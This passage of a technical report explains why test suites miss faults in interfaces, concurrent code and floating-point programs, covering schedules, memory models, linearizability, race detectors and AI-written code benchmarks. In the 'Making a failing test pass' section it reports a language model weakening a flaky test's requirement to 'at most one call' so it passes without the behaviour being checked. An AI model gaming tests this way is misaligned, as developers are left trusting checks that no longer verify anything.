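Xie and colleagues also tried the agents' inputs on programs that AtCoder had rejected. When failures for slowness are left out, the five agents' suites detected 91.9–93.2% of the faulty programs, compared with 93.6% for the official suites and 82.7% for the same number of random inputs.

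### Faults in interfaces

No comparable measurement seems to exist for how well ordinary test suites detect faults in an interface's appearance, though some studies come close. In one, *Fragment-Based Test Generation For Web Apps*, Yandrapally and Mesbah (2021) altered recorded web pages by changing text, replacing tags and deleting sections, then tried different ways of comparing the altered pages with the originals.

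In one study, comparing the pages' HTML structure missed 26.5% of 3,042 visible changes. Comparing images of the whole page missed 4.4%, but flagged 52% of 6,013 pages that had no relevant change. The study's own method, which compares parts of pages and learns which parts normally vary, missed 1.3% and wrongly flagged 9.4%. However, the inserted faults did not directly alter colours, spacing or positions, so the results provide little evidence of how well these methods detect many of the faults that make a page look wrong.

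Other experiments are much smaller. *Classifying and Qualifying GUI Defects* (2017) describes 65 faults planted in one drawing program, and *AI-powered software testing tools* (2024) reports a trial of one commercial visual-testing tool on nine altered pages.

Records of real faults suggest that testing components separately leaves gaps. *All Green, Still Broken* (2026) describes a rental-search website with 1,553 passing test cases. Of the website's 252 bug fixes, 110 concerned boundaries that the component tests did not check. These figures do not give a miss rate, because nobody knows how many faults the tests prevented.

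The same problem appears in multiplayer games. *GameEngineBench* (La, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested game code written by agents. Sixty-four submissions passed every check within a single copy of the game world but failed checks on a connected player's copy.

The closest parallel to the kernel study's breakdown by family is an experiment on vision-language models, which interpret both images and text. In *DiffSpot*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 3,900 pairs of web-page screenshots that differed in one visible style property, such as a colour or a margin. The best of 13 models identified 40.7% of the changes. One model identified 87% of changes to the alignment of a row of elements, but the median model identified only 4% of changes to line height. These detection rates are for models asked to describe a difference, not for the test suites that developers normally use.

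## Why can concurrent code pass its tests and be wrong?

A test of a concurrent program usually fixes the input and leaves the schedule to the machine. The shortest example of the trouble this causes is the lost update. A shared counter starts at 0, and threads A and B each add 1 to it. In source code this looks like a single step, but each thread reads the counter, adds 1 privately and writes the result back. Only the reads and writes can affect the other thread, which leaves six possible schedules:

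| Schedule | Final value |
|---|---|
| A reads 0, A writes 1, B reads 1, B writes 2 | 2 |
| B reads 0, B writes 1, A reads 1, A writes 2 | 2 |
| A reads 0, B reads 0, A writes 1, B writes 1 | 1 |
| A reads 0, B reads 0, B writes 1, A writes 1 | 1 |
| B reads 0, A reads 0, A writes 1, B writes 1 | 1 |
| B reads 0, A reads 0, B writes 1, A writes 1 | 1 |

A test that checks for a result of 2 will usually pass, because starting a thread takes much longer than adding 1 to a number. One thread has usually finished before the other begins. If all six orderings were equally likely, the test would fail two times in three, and the fault would be easy to notice.

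Sewell and Flur (2026), in *Relaxed Memory*, their draft course notes, show how rare overlap can be. In their experiment, each thread writes to one variable and then reads the other thread's variable, so there are again six schedules, and the threads overlap in four of them. They ran this a million times on an x86 processor, with software that started both threads at roughly the same moment. In 999,932 runs, the result was the one expected if one thread ran entirely before the other. Only 54 runs gave the result that the four overlapping schedules produce. (The other 14 gave a result that no schedule can explain.)

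A counter would lose updates at a different rate, because both threads use the same variable. But if it lost an update in 54 of every million runs, a test repeated 1,000 times would have a 95% chance of passing every time.

### The number of schedules

Suppose two threads take n steps each. A schedule has 2n positions, and choosing which n of them belong to the first thread settles everything else, so the number of schedules is

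C(2n, n) = (2n)! ÷ (n!)²

This gives 6 schedules for n = 2, 184,756 for n = 10 and about 138 billion for n = 20. Three threads of 10 steps each have about 5.6 trillion schedules.

These figures overstate the number of different behaviours. If A's next step uses one variable and B's uses another, swapping the two steps changes nothing, and locks rule out many schedules. Even so, a tester can't expect to cover the remaining schedules by running the program and waiting for them to occur.

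### Why repetition adds little

The same code on the same machine under a similar load tends to switch between threads in similar places, so repeating a test mostly repeats the same few schedules.

In *Finding and Reproducing Heisenbugs in Concurrent Programs*, Musuvathi, Qadeer and colleagues describe a Microsoft library whose nightly tests repeated each concurrent scenario hundreds to millions of times. One night, a test that had not failed for many months never finished. When the researchers reran it normally, it always passed. They then ran it with a tool that controls the thread schedule, which found a deadlock after trying 6,737 different schedules in just over 20 seconds.

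The fault occurred only when two worker threads paused at the wrong moments. The first paused after registering to process a set of tasks but before receiving them. The second, which was cancelling those tasks, then paused after handling the first task. The code had not recorded that a cancellation was under way, so the first worker resumed and processed tasks it should have left alone.

Musuvathi and colleagues note that adding debugging statements to a program can also hide such a fault, because the statements change the timing and sometimes make the schedules that trigger it much less likely.

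The 3/N bound on the failure probability applies only to the schedules that the test machine tends to produce, so a million passes on a lightly loaded laptop are little evidence of how often the code will fail on a busier server with more processors.

Elastic's *Concurrency bugs in Lucene* describes a more recent case in a widely used search library. Lucene numbers the changes to its documents, and when it saves pending changes, it calculates the highest number that the threads still working could need. In rare thread schedules, two of those threads took on another document before the save finished and pushed the numbers past that limit. An update could then succeed when it should have failed. An engineer first blamed a different gap in the synchronisation. Two engineers took several days to find the real cause, and the fix was about 10 lines long.

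### Results that no schedule explains

So far, each run has followed some schedule of the steps in the source code. Real machines do not guarantee even this. Sewell and Flur's experiment is a standard litmus test, a tiny program that shows which results a machine allows. Both variables start at 0:

| Thread A | Thread B |
|---|---|
| x = 1 | y = 1 |
| r1 = y | r2 = x |

In any schedule, one of the two writes comes first. The other thread reads that variable only after making its own write, so it must read 1. Therefore, no schedule can end with r1 and r2 both 0, but this happened in 14 of the million x86 runs. On an iPhone 7's Arm processor, it happened in about 7.1 million of 1.2 billion runs (0.6%), nearly 200 times as often as the result of ordinary overlap, where both threads read 1.

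research!rsc's *Hardware Memory Models* (2021), a blog post on the subject, explains the x86 result. Each processor puts its writes in a private queue and carries on while they make their way to shared memory. Both threads can queue their writes and then read the old zeros before either write arrives. An instruction called a memory barrier prevents this, by making a processor empty its queue before the next read.

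A memory model is a set of rules for which results a processor or programming language may produce, and these rules differ between processors. Suppose one thread changes x from 0 to 1 and then sets a "done" flag, while another waits for the flag and prints x. If the compiler translates the code line by line, an x86 machine always prints 1, but an Arm machine can print 0. Repeating the test on an x86 laptop will never expose the Arm result. Compilers also rearrange code, and their usual optimisations could make this program print 0 or wait forever on either machine.

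Code can also work for years before new hardware exposes a fault. In 1997, developers moving the operating system Plan 9 to Intel's Pentium Pro found that some of its synchronisation code relied on the two-zeros result being impossible. An Intel architect explained that earlier multiprocessor systems could, in theory, have produced that result too. The new chip had larger queues and produced it more often.

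These surprises occur only when a program has a data race, which is two unsynchronised accesses to the same memory, at least one of them a write. *Fray* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a Java program without data races always behaves as if it followed some schedule. Such a program can still be wrong. The paper's example is a short program in which one thread waits for a signal and the other sends it. If the signal is sent before the first thread starts waiting, that thread misses it and waits forever. Even if the signal arrives, the two threads may store their results in the wrong order. Despite these bugs, the program often finishes correctly.

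The counter can fail this way too. If each thread takes a lock to read, releases it, and takes it again to write, there is no data race, but all six schedules remain possible and four of them lose an update.

### Which results are correct?

Even a tester who could try every schedule would need an oracle that takes the schedule into account. Suppose threads A and B add x and y, respectively, to an empty queue at the same time, and the queue should return items in the order they were added. A test that requires x to come out first will wrongly reject a correct queue whenever y was added first. But a test that always accepts either order will pass a faulty queue that returns y first even when A finished adding x before B started.

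Herlihy and Wing's *Linearizability* defines a rule that avoids both errors. Each operation must appear to take effect at one instant between its call and its return. Overlapping operations may take effect in either order, but an operation that returned before another began must come first.

For the exact definition, let a history H be the list of calls and returns in the order in which they happened. Let before(H) be the set of pairs (e₁, e₂) for which e₁ returned before the call of e₂. H is linearizable if adding zero or more returns to its end can produce a history H′ such that

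1. complete(H′) is equivalent to some legal sequential history S, and
2. before(H′) ⊆ before(S).

Here complete(H′) is H′ without the calls that still have no return. A sequential history has one operation at a time, and is legal if it obeys the object's single-threaded specification. Two histories are equivalent if every thread makes the same calls and gets the same returns in the same order in both. The added returns allow for an operation that has taken effect while its caller is still waiting.

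The second condition includes a correction from *Linearizability* (Sela, Herlihy and Petrank, 2021), a paper on a misprint in the original. The 1990 definition has H instead of H′ in this condition, which allows unfinished operations to be reordered. Suppose a variable holds 0. A reads it and gets 1, and then B begins to write 1 but doesn't finish. The corrected condition rules this out, but the misprinted one allows it because it lets B's write come before A's read, which had already ended.

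Herlihy and Wing illustrate the rule with four histories of a queue, given here in slightly shortened form:

| What happened, in order | Linearizable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A starts adding x; B starts adding y; both calls return; B removes x; A removes y | Yes | The additions overlapped, so x may have gone in first |
| A adds x and the call returns; B starts adding y; A starts a removal; B's call returns; A gets y | No | x went in before y, and nobody removed x |
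| A starts adding x; B removes x; A's call has not returned | Yes | The addition may take effect before it returns |
| A and B add x and y; A removes y; C removes y | No | y went in once and came out twice |

For the first history, S can be add x, add y, remove x, remove y. If y had come out first, S could have been add y, add x, remove y, remove x, so either result is correct.

In the second history, A's call to add x returned before B's call began, so S must add x first. A queue can then return y only after some operation removes x, and none in this history does. No legal S exists, so this one run is enough to show that the queue is faulty.

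Linearizability applies to single operations, not sequences of them. A counter whose read and write are each linearizable can still lose updates when threads read the value, add 1 and write the result back. To catch this, the tester has to decide that "add 1" should be one operation. If the counter starts at 0, a final value of 1 after two completed additions then violates linearizability.

### Making a failing test pass

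Testers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on unchanged code. The test may be at fault, but its failures may also be the only sign of a real race. *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests*, by Luo, Hariri and colleagues, covers 201 changes that developers made to fix flaky tests in 51 open-source projects. In 24% of cases the developers changed the program being tested, and 94% of those changes fixed a bug in it.

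If a test makes thread B sleep for a second before it touches the counter, thread A will almost always have finished, and the test will pass. The race can still occur for users, because their threads do not sleep. Luo and colleagues describe a test of the database HBase that paused for two seconds to let a server respond and failed whenever the server took longer. The developers replaced the pause with a call that waits for the response itself, for up to three minutes.

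Developers often respond to a flaky test by just adjusting its guessed waiting time. *Time-based Repair* found that they had done this in 31 of 49 flaky web tests, including some that were flaky for another reason.

Each flaky test in that study, *Time-based Repair for Asynchronous Wait Flaky Tests in Web Testing* (2023), used a result without properly waiting for it. At Microsoft, Lam, Muşlu and colleagues reran tests that developers believed they had fixed with longer delays, and found that some still failed just as often as before (*A Study on the Lifecycle of Flaky Tests*).

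Coding agents do not seem to be worse than people in this respect. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) reports that agents' tests show more signs of flakiness overall than human-written tests, but have a slightly lower rate of waiting patterns of this kind (1.4% against 1.9%).

Luo and colleagues report that Google reran a failing test 10 times and labelled it flaky if any rerun passed. A test that fails in half of all runs because of a race has less than a one in a thousand chance of failing all 10 reruns, so Google's procedure would nearly always label it flaky. Microsoft's system retried a failing test once, reported flaky tests to developers and, by default, suppressed their later failures for 30 days. It suppressed more than 218,000 failures in six projects between May and August 2019.

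Weakening a test can also make it pass. In *FlakyGuard*, Li, Behrang and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a flaky test from Uber without the code it tested. The test required a background task to make a certain call, but sometimes ended before the task had done so. The model changed the requirement to "at most one call", which a program that never makes the call also satisfies. When given the relevant code, a model made the test wait for the task instead.

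**Global locks.** If each thread must hold a lock from its read of the counter until its write, only the two schedules that end in 2 remain. This is a proper fix for a counter, but a single lock around everything a program does removes the concurrency along with the race. Suppose 10 threads each handle a request that spends 100 milliseconds waiting for a database. Together they need about 100 milliseconds, but if each must hold the same lock throughout, they need a second.

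A test that compares outputs cannot detect this loss, because the answers are the same. A time limit could, but running times vary with the machine and its load, so a strict limit would make the test flaky again. A single lock also lets one slow thread hold up the rest, because if a thread stalls while it has exclusive access, the others cannot make progress (Herlihy, *A Methodology for Implementing Highly Concurrent Data Objects*).

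A program can also avoid races by never starting a second thread. *CONCUR* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models, of which GPT-5 was the strongest, on 115 concurrency problems in Java. Of the 2,645 programs, 23 ran on a single thread although the task required several. In 19 of these, the model had designed the code for several threads but never started them, which looks more like unfinished work than an attempt to evade a check.

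### Deadlock and starvation

Locks can also cause deadlock, in which each thread in a group is waiting for something that only another thread in the group can provide. Suppose a bank transfer locks the paying account and then the receiving one. Thread A transfers money from account 1 to account 2 while thread B transfers money from account 2 to account 1. If A locks account 1 and B locks account 2 before either takes its second lock, both wait forever. In most test runs, one transfer finishes before the other starts, so the deadlock doesn't occur.

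In starvation, by contrast, a thread could continue if it got its turn, but other threads always go first. Suppose any number of threads may read a file at once, but a thread that wants to write must wait until no thread is reading. If new readers keep starting before earlier ones finish, the writer waits forever. A test with 10 readers would probably miss this, because the readers eventually finish and the writer can then proceed.

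Deadlock and starvation both look like a slow program from outside, and no amount of waiting can disprove the liveness property that every transfer eventually finishes. A tester can confirm a deadlock by looking inside the program. If A holds lock 1 and waits for lock 2, B holds lock 2 and waits for lock 1, and neither can give up or be interrupted, then neither will ever proceed. Looking inside isn't enough to confirm starvation in the same way, because the next gap between readers might let the writer in, however long it has waited. The tester would also need to know something about the order in which the lock grants access, or how readers arrive.

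Huang and colleagues reported 68 deadlocks and 77 race conditions from their checks, but no starvation. They suggest the programs were simple enough for every thread to get a turn. Their starvation check also looked only for threads that never ran, so it would have missed a writer thread that started normally and then waited forever.

Herlihy calls an object lock-free if some thread always completes an operation in a finite number of steps, and wait-free if every thread does. A lock-free object cannot deadlock, but an individual thread may still starve.

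## What checks concurrent code better?

Simply repeating a test leaves thread scheduling to the machine. Some tools extract more information from each run by working out how its threads synchronised. Others control the schedules, or check a design before anyone has written the code.

### Race detectors

A common kind of race detector watches one run and works out which steps had to happen in the order they did. This order, known as happens-before, comes from a few rules:

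- Each step of a thread happens before that thread's later steps.
- Releasing a lock happens before the next time any thread takes it.
- Starting a thread happens before its first step, and its last step happens before another thread stops waiting for it to end.
- If a happens before b, and b happens before c, then a happens before c.

When looking for data races, the detector counts two accesses as unsynchronised if neither happens before the other.

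Suppose threads A and B each add 1 to a shared counter that starts at 0, without using a lock, and A happens to finish before B begins. The counter ends at 2, so an ordinary test passes. The detector still reports a race, because nothing made B wait for A. It detects this by keeping a clock for each thread, which records how much of every other thread's work must already have happened. When a thread takes a lock, the detector updates that thread's clock from the clock of the thread that last released the lock. B never took a lock, so its clock doesn't include A's write.

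The detector can miss a race depending on which thread takes a lock first. Suppose thread A writes to x and then takes and releases a lock, while thread B takes and releases the same lock and then reads x. If A gets the lock first, its write happens before B's read and the detector reports nothing. If B gets it first, nothing orders the write and the read, and the detector reports a race.

A program with no data races can still be wrong, as the counter is when it loses updates without one. Developers also tolerate some races. Thomson, Donaldson and Betts found data races in 30 of the 49 buggy test programs in *Concurrency Testing Using Controlled Schedulers*, and as far as they knew, the programs' developers did not regard those races as the bugs.

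### Controlled scheduling and replay

In controlled scheduling, a tool runs one thread at a time and chooses which thread goes next at each switch. The tool can record its choices and repeat them, so a developer can replay a failing run.

Fray, Li and colleagues' tool for Java, does this with extra locks called shadow locks. Each combination of thread and shared resource has one, and Fray's scheduler holds them all at the start. A thread must take its shadow lock before using the resource. The scheduler releases one to let a thread run, and that thread continues until it finishes or has to wait. If no thread can continue, Fray reports a deadlock. The program's own locks stay in place, so Fray can run ordinary Java programs without replacing parts of the language.

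Fray switches threads only where they synchronise, for example when taking a lock. If a program has no data races, then between those points no other thread can change the data that a thread is using, so delaying a switch until the next synchronisation point does not change the result. Li and colleagues prove that if such a program has a concurrency bug, some schedule that Fray can produce exposes it. The proof assumes that only the schedule makes the program's behaviour vary, and it doesn't guarantee that a particular search will find the right schedule.

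In a comparison on 53 small programs and real bugs, Fray, Java PathFinder and rr each had up to ten minutes per program to try random schedules. Fray found 46 of the bugs, Java PathFinder 27 and rr 26. Data races, which Fray's default search does not cover, caused six of the seven bugs it missed.

The larger trial used existing tests from Kafka Streams, Lucene and Guava, three widely used Java projects. Li and colleagues took all 2,664 tests that start more than one thread and ran each for ten minutes. The projects' developers run these tests regularly and expect them to pass. Fray made 371 of them fail, which led to reports of 18 distinct bugs. Developers had confirmed 16 and fixed 12 by the time of the paper. With random schedules, rr made only five fail, and Java PathFinder could not run any of the tests because it doesn't support parts of Java that they use.

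One of the bugs had been in Kafka for about four years. Two threads trying to close the same stream could both check that it was still open before either closed it. The first thread then marked the stream as finished, and the second tried to mark it as closing, which broke a rule the developers had written into the code. They already had tests that could trigger the bug, but the threads in those tests had never run in the order needed to do so. The fix took more than a week of discussion, and the researchers used Fray to check that it had not introduced new concurrency bugs.

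Replay also helped with the Lucene numbering fault, where an update could succeed when it should have failed. Developers had tried several fixes over six months before Fray gave them a failing schedule they could repeat.

Some of the failures Fray finds are very unlikely in practice, because it skips pauses and lets timed waits end at any moment. For example, if one thread sleeps for ten seconds while another sets a flag, Fray may wake the first thread before the second has done anything. Java's rules allow this, but some developers were unwilling to fix such cases. With one of Fray's search strategies, 204 of the 363 failing tests involved timed waits.

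### Exhaustive search within a bound

A tool that controls the schedule can also try every possible schedule. It runs the program once, goes back to a point where it could have chosen a different thread, and runs it again with that choice. For two threads of ten steps each, this takes 184,756 runs.

A checker can shorten its search through thread schedules by limiting preemptions, which are switches away from a thread that could have continued. With two threads of ten steps that never wait for each other, only two schedules have no preemptions. Eighteen have exactly one, since either thread can go first and the switch can come after any of its first nine steps. Another 162 have two, so a limit of two leaves 182 schedules.

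If a tool finishes this search without finding a bug, any bug that the test could still trigger needs at least three preemptions. In the programs Thomson and colleagues studied, similar searches exposed 45 of the 49 bugs, and 44 of those 45 needed no more than two preemptions. However, one of the 49 reportedly needs at least five.

**Skipping equivalent schedules.** Partial-order reduction skips schedules that differ from one already tried only in the order of steps that don't affect each other. Suppose each of the two threads uses a shared variable in only one of its ten steps. All 184,756 schedules then fall into two groups, depending on which thread uses the variable first, and trying one schedule from each group is enough.

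This loses nothing if the tool correctly identifies which steps are independent. It saves much less work when threads use shared data in most of their steps, and the number of groups can still grow too large to search.

### Probabilistic concurrency testing

*A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs*, by Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues, describes a way to choose schedules at random that gives every run a minimum chance of exposing a bug. That chance depends on the bug's depth, the smallest number of ordering requirements sufficient to trigger it.

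If a program crashes whenever thread B reads a value before thread A sets it, the bug has depth 1. The lost update has depth 2, because each thread must read the counter before the other writes to it.

For a program with n threads and at most k steps, a search for bugs of depth d works as follows:

1. Give the threads different random priorities, keeping d − 1 lower priorities in reserve.
2. Choose d − 1 of the k steps at random as change points.
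3. Always run the highest-priority thread that is able to continue. When a thread reaches a change point, lower it to the reserved priority for that point.

Each run then exposes a given bug of depth d with a probability of at least

1 / (n · k^(d−1))

For a bug of depth 1, the thread that has to act late only needs to get the lowest priority, which happens with probability 1/n. Each further ordering requirement needs a change point at the right step, which multiplies the probability by 1/k. The full proof also covers threads that block each other.

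For a program with four threads and 1,000 steps in total, the guarantee is:

| Depth | Minimum chance per run | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4 | 11 |
| 2 | 1 in 4,000 | About 12,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 4 million | About 12 million |

If each thread takes 250 of the steps, there are more than 10⁵⁹⁷ schedules. The method can work with so few runs because any schedule that meets a few ordering requirements is enough.

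The real chance is often higher than the minimum. The two-thread counter has four steps, so the formula gives 1/8. But an update is lost whenever the one change point falls between the first thread's read and its write, which happens in a quarter of runs. The formula gives half that because it doesn't assume that the update can be lost whichever thread goes first.

Choosing a thread at random before every step works even better for the counter, exposing the lost update in half of runs. It works badly when a bug appears only if one thread gets far ahead of another. If thread A must take 20 steps before thread B takes its first, random choices produce that order about once in a million runs, while giving each thread a random priority produces it in half of runs.

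Thomson and colleagues compared these methods on their 49 programs, giving each method up to 100,000 schedules per program (fewer for two of the programs):

| Method | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| Probabilistic concurrency testing, with d = 3 | 48 |
| Limiting departures from a fixed scheduling rule | 45 |
| Random choice at every step | 43 |
| Limiting preemptions | 38 |
| Exhaustive search without a limit | 33 |

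Choosing schedules at random did surprisingly well, partly because many of the bugs were easy to find. It exposed 18 of them in at least half of its runs. An unlimited search did worst because it could not try every schedule. A search that starts by changing the latest decisions can use its whole budget on schedules that differ only near the end.

Unlike the 3/N bound for ordinary repetition, the probability guarantee doesn't depend on which schedules the test machine tends to run. But it covers only the input in the test, and it depends on the bug's depth, which is unknown until the bug is found. Gao (2022) notes in *Probabilistic Testing for Weak Memory Concurrency* that the guarantee also fails under weak memory models, where a run can have results that no schedule could produce.

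### Deterministic simulation

Many concurrent systems run on several machines, which can crash or lose contact with each other. Fray cannot control these failures. Li (2025) writes in *Custom scheduler*, a mailing-list discussion, that the approach "cannot test distributed systems".

Deterministic simulation runs the whole system inside one process and replaces the network, clock and storage with simulated versions. A random generator decides when messages arrive and which parts fail. Starting the generator from the same number, called a seed, reproduces the run. The simulator can also skip waiting time, so a test can cover long timeouts quickly.

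Dominik Tornow, the founder of Resonate, describes using such a simulator with a coding agent. Resonate makes software for durable execution, which lets a program that crashes resume where it stopped. The company wants agents to use one specification to build versions of its server for different databases and messaging systems.

*The Prompt Is the Platform* (Tornow, 2026) describes an agent's first attempt at a server, written in Rust on the Postgres database. The specification described the required behaviour without mentioning a particular database. The server passed basic tests and worked when nothing went wrong, but it broke under concurrency and when processes or the network failed.

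A person then worked with the agent on a more concrete specification, which set out the database tables, the indices, the queries and where each transaction should begin and end. From it, the agent built a server that Tornow describes as fit for production. Transaction boundaries matter for concurrency because they determine which database operations take effect together. For example, if a balance is read in one transaction and updated in another, another thread may change it in between.

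For the next version, on the messaging system NATS, the agent had to find a working design itself. The team gave it a Python simulator that copied the relevant behaviour of NATS, including reads that return old data. Suppose a stored value has changed from "foo" to "bar" to "baz". A read may still return "foo", labelled version 0. If the program then tries to update version 0, the store rejects the update because the current version is 2. A correct program has to handle both the old value and the rejected update.

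The simulator recorded whether each read returned an out-of-date value and what the latest value was. The program under test had no access to this information, but the agent could use it afterwards to work out why a run had failed. Once its design worked in simulation, the agent used it to write a concrete specification and then wrote the real server.

This is one founder's account, without fault counts or a comparison with other ways of working. Tornow also argues that the specification is now the company's main product, so the account may give it too much credit. But the first server did pass basic tests, and those tests had not pinned down how it behaved under concurrency.

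A simulation can only find faults that can occur in its model of the outside world. If the real network can deliver a message twice but the simulated one never does, no seed will expose a fault that depends on duplicate messages. Random seeds also leave some schedules and failures untried.

### Checking recorded histories

A tester can record the calls and returns in a run and check afterwards whether they fit the rules. One such rule, linearizability, requires each operation to appear to take effect at one instant between its call and its return. To check it, a program searches for an order of operations that would produce the recorded results.

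Suppose a counter starts at 0, and two overlapping calls each add 1 and return the new value. Both return 1. Whichever call took effect first, the other should have returned 2, so the counter is faulty. The checker can detect this without access to the code or to the order in which the steps inside the calls ran.

Checking can be slow because there are so many possible orders. Twenty operations that all overlap can be ordered in about 2.4 quintillion ways. A checker can abandon an order as soon as one result is wrong, but the problem is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast for every history. Testers therefore keep histories short. They can also check each object separately, because Herlihy and Wing proved that a history is linearizable exactly when each object's part of it is linearizable.

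A history checker only checks the runs it receives, so something else has to produce the difficult ones. Lincheck, the tool that *Brief Announcement* presents, generates concurrent tests from a list of a data structure's operations. Li and colleagues tried Fray on nine data-structure bugs that Lincheck had found. Fray's best strategy found eight of them, but only after the researchers wrote the tests and expected results by hand. It missed a bug in Kotlin because several tasks shared one thread, which left Fray with nothing to reorder.

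### Model checking a design

A model checker takes a description of a system's possible states and steps, and explores every state the system can reach. The description can be a design for code that hasn't been written yet.

When two threads each add 1 to a counter, the state consists of the counter's value, how far each thread has got, and any value a thread has read but not yet used. Starting from 0, there are 12 reachable states. In one of them, both threads have finished but the counter is 1. The model checker reports the steps that lead to this state, and the designer can see that reading and writing must be a single operation. With that change, only four states are reachable, and the counter is always 2 when both threads have finished.

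Model checking can also refute some liveness properties, which no finite number of ordinary test runs can do. If a design has finitely many states, a run that goes on forever must eventually repeat a state, so the checker can look for a loop in which a request goes unanswered. The designer still has to specify which loops are realistic, because a scheduler that never runs one of the threads would leave that thread's requests unanswered in almost any design.

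A correct design doesn't guarantee correct code. A programmer could implement the counter design's "add 1" as two separate steps, reading the value and then writing back the new one. The design would still pass the model checker, but the program would lose updates. Designs also leave out details to keep the number of states small enough to check, and a fault may lie in one of those details.

Some model checkers avoid this gap by exploring the code itself, as Java PathFinder does for Java. But real code has far more states than a design, so users usually have to limit the search.

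### Choosing the workload and the property

All of these methods depend on which scenarios the tester chooses. The bank transfer that can deadlock when two customers pay each other will never deadlock in a test that only moves money from account 1 to account 2, however the threads are scheduled. A model with two threads will miss a fault that occurs only with three.

They also need a property to check. A tool can detect a crash or a deadlock without a description of what the program is for, but it can detect a lost deposit only if someone has specified what the balance should be.

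### Checking AI-written code

Huang and colleagues used Java PathFinder to judge the programs in CONCUR, their benchmark of concurrency problems. They based 43 of the problems on a textbook and added 72 variations. The instructions limited the number of threads and repetitions to keep the search small. A program passed if it compiled and Java PathFinder reported no errors within limits on time and search depth.

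| Model | Passed on the first attempt | Passed at least once in three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.4% | 91.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.8% | 79.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.1% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4o | 60.0% | 82.6% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 49.6% | 61.7% |
| Mistral (7B) | 2.6% | 12.2% |

These models are no longer the strongest available, so the rates are weak evidence of what current models can do. The higher rates for three attempts are useful only to someone with a checker that can pick out the working program.

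Many of the weaker models' programs did not compile. The programs that did compile failed because of race conditions, deadlocks, unhandled errors or a missing main method.

Some programs failed because Java PathFinder stopped early, for example after running out of resources. Huang and colleagues counted these programs as wrong because the checker had worked on the reference solutions. These early stops account for 15 of Claude Opus 4.1's 37 failures, so some of its rejected programs may have been correct.

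To check for wrongly accepted programs, the researchers also read 115 of the 829 that had passed on the first attempt. They confirmed that 106 (92%) were correct. Of the other nine, four passed wrong values between threads, two ended threads improperly, two had threads that did not interact, and one had incomplete classes.

In one of these programs, each thread created its own copy of an object that the threads were supposed to share. The threads shared nothing, so there was no race or deadlock to find, and the program passed without doing the hard part of the task. Java PathFinder could have caught the mistake if the program had included a check that one thread could see another's changes. The 92% therefore measures how well passing the checker predicts that a program is correct on these problems. It does not measure how many correct programs the checker rejected.

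CONCUR tests whether models can write concurrent code but doesn't test whether they can repair it. DAPLab's *ConcurBugBench* (2026) is meant to test whether agents can find, trigger and repair about 200 real concurrency bugs in four programming languages, but it was still in development in July 2026.

### Agents that choose the schedule

An agent can also help test concurrent code by suggesting which schedules to try. In *REINS* (Zhang, Pasareanu and Yang, 2026), an agent reads the code, studies which threads used which variables in earlier runs, and suggests how a bug might occur. It then writes a short plan specifying which events must happen in which order. A controlled scheduler follows the plan where it can and makes the remaining choices at random. The agent uses the results to revise the plan or drop the idea.

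One of the bugs it found was in SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine. SpiderMonkey keeps a flag that shows whether any WebAssembly code is loaded, and skips a memory safety check if the flag is off. When the main thread removed the last piece of code, it could pause just before turning the flag off. Another thread could then load new code and turn the flag on, after which the main thread would resume and turn it off. With the check skipped, the next invalid memory access would crash the program.

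The agent's first plan had the main thread make its mistaken update after the other thread loaded its code. The threads ran in that order, but the program didn't crash, because the other thread loaded more code and turned the flag back on before the next invalid access. The second plan required the invalid access to happen before the other thread turned the flag back on, and the program crashed.

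REINS found six previously unknown bugs in two Mozilla projects, and developers confirmed and fixed three of them. On a benchmark with 1,500 inserted bugs, it found 769 in five hours per program version, compared with 731 for the best existing method and 439 for random scheduling. Its lead over the best existing method is small, and the researchers ran each tool only once. REINS did worse on some programs where the bug appeared only after many precise switches had built up a particular value.

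On 52 smaller programs, REINS found 48 bugs and the best existing method found 47. REINS needed no more than about 100 schedules for each bug, while the other methods sometimes needed thousands. But the agent's reasoning made REINS 100 to 1,000 times slower overall. Zhang and colleagues suggest using fast random scheduling for the easy bugs and keeping the agent for the hard ones.

The agent's ideas don't count as evidence until a run confirms them. In a closer study of five program versions, only 17.6% of the ideas that REINS tested led to a bug. REINS also detects a bug only if it causes a crash, a failed check or a hang. If a program loses a deposit and then finishes normally, REINS will miss the bug unless someone has added a check on the balance.

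## Why does a numerical tolerance misjudge programs?

Because correct floating-point programs can disagree slightly, a tester has to decide how much difference from the reference to allow.

### Rounding depends on the order of operations

A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant decimal digits, so the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. Just above 1 the gap is about 0.0000001, and near 100 million it is 8. Suppose a program adds three numbers, 100,000,000, 1 and −100,000,000, in two different orders:

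(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

In the first line, the computer cannot store 100,000,001, so it rounds to 100,000,000 and the 1 disappears.

The order of addition also matters when all the numbers are positive. If a program repeatedly adds 1 to a single-precision running total, the total gets stuck at 16,777,216. The next number the format can represent is 16,777,218, and 16,777,217 rounds back down. A program that first adds the ones in pairs can get past that point, because it adds 2 each time.

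A graphics processor splits a long sum among many threads, so the order of the additions depends on how a kernel divides the work. PyTorch's documentation page *Numerical accuracy* (2026) warns that mathematically identical calculations may give slightly different results. Results can also differ between PyTorch releases and between a CPU and a graphics processor. Even the first matrix product in a batch may differ from the same product calculated alone.

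### The usual check

Most numerical tests compare each output x with a reference value y and accept it if

|x − y| ≤ atol + rtol · |y|

Here atol is the absolute tolerance and rtol the relative tolerance. A kernel passes only if every element of its output satisfies the inequality.

The relative term lets the allowed difference grow with the reference, as rounding errors usually do. With both tolerances at 10⁻⁴, a reference of 1,000 allows a difference of about 0.1, while a reference of 1 allows 0.0002. The absolute term is for results close to zero, where the rounding error may be larger than the number itself, as a reply in the PyTorch forum thread *What is the mathematical terms or idea for torch.isclose?* explains. For example, 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3 should be zero, but in 64-bit arithmetic one order of operations gives about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ and another gives 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷. Both are good answers,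 but a purely relative test would fail because one is twice the other.

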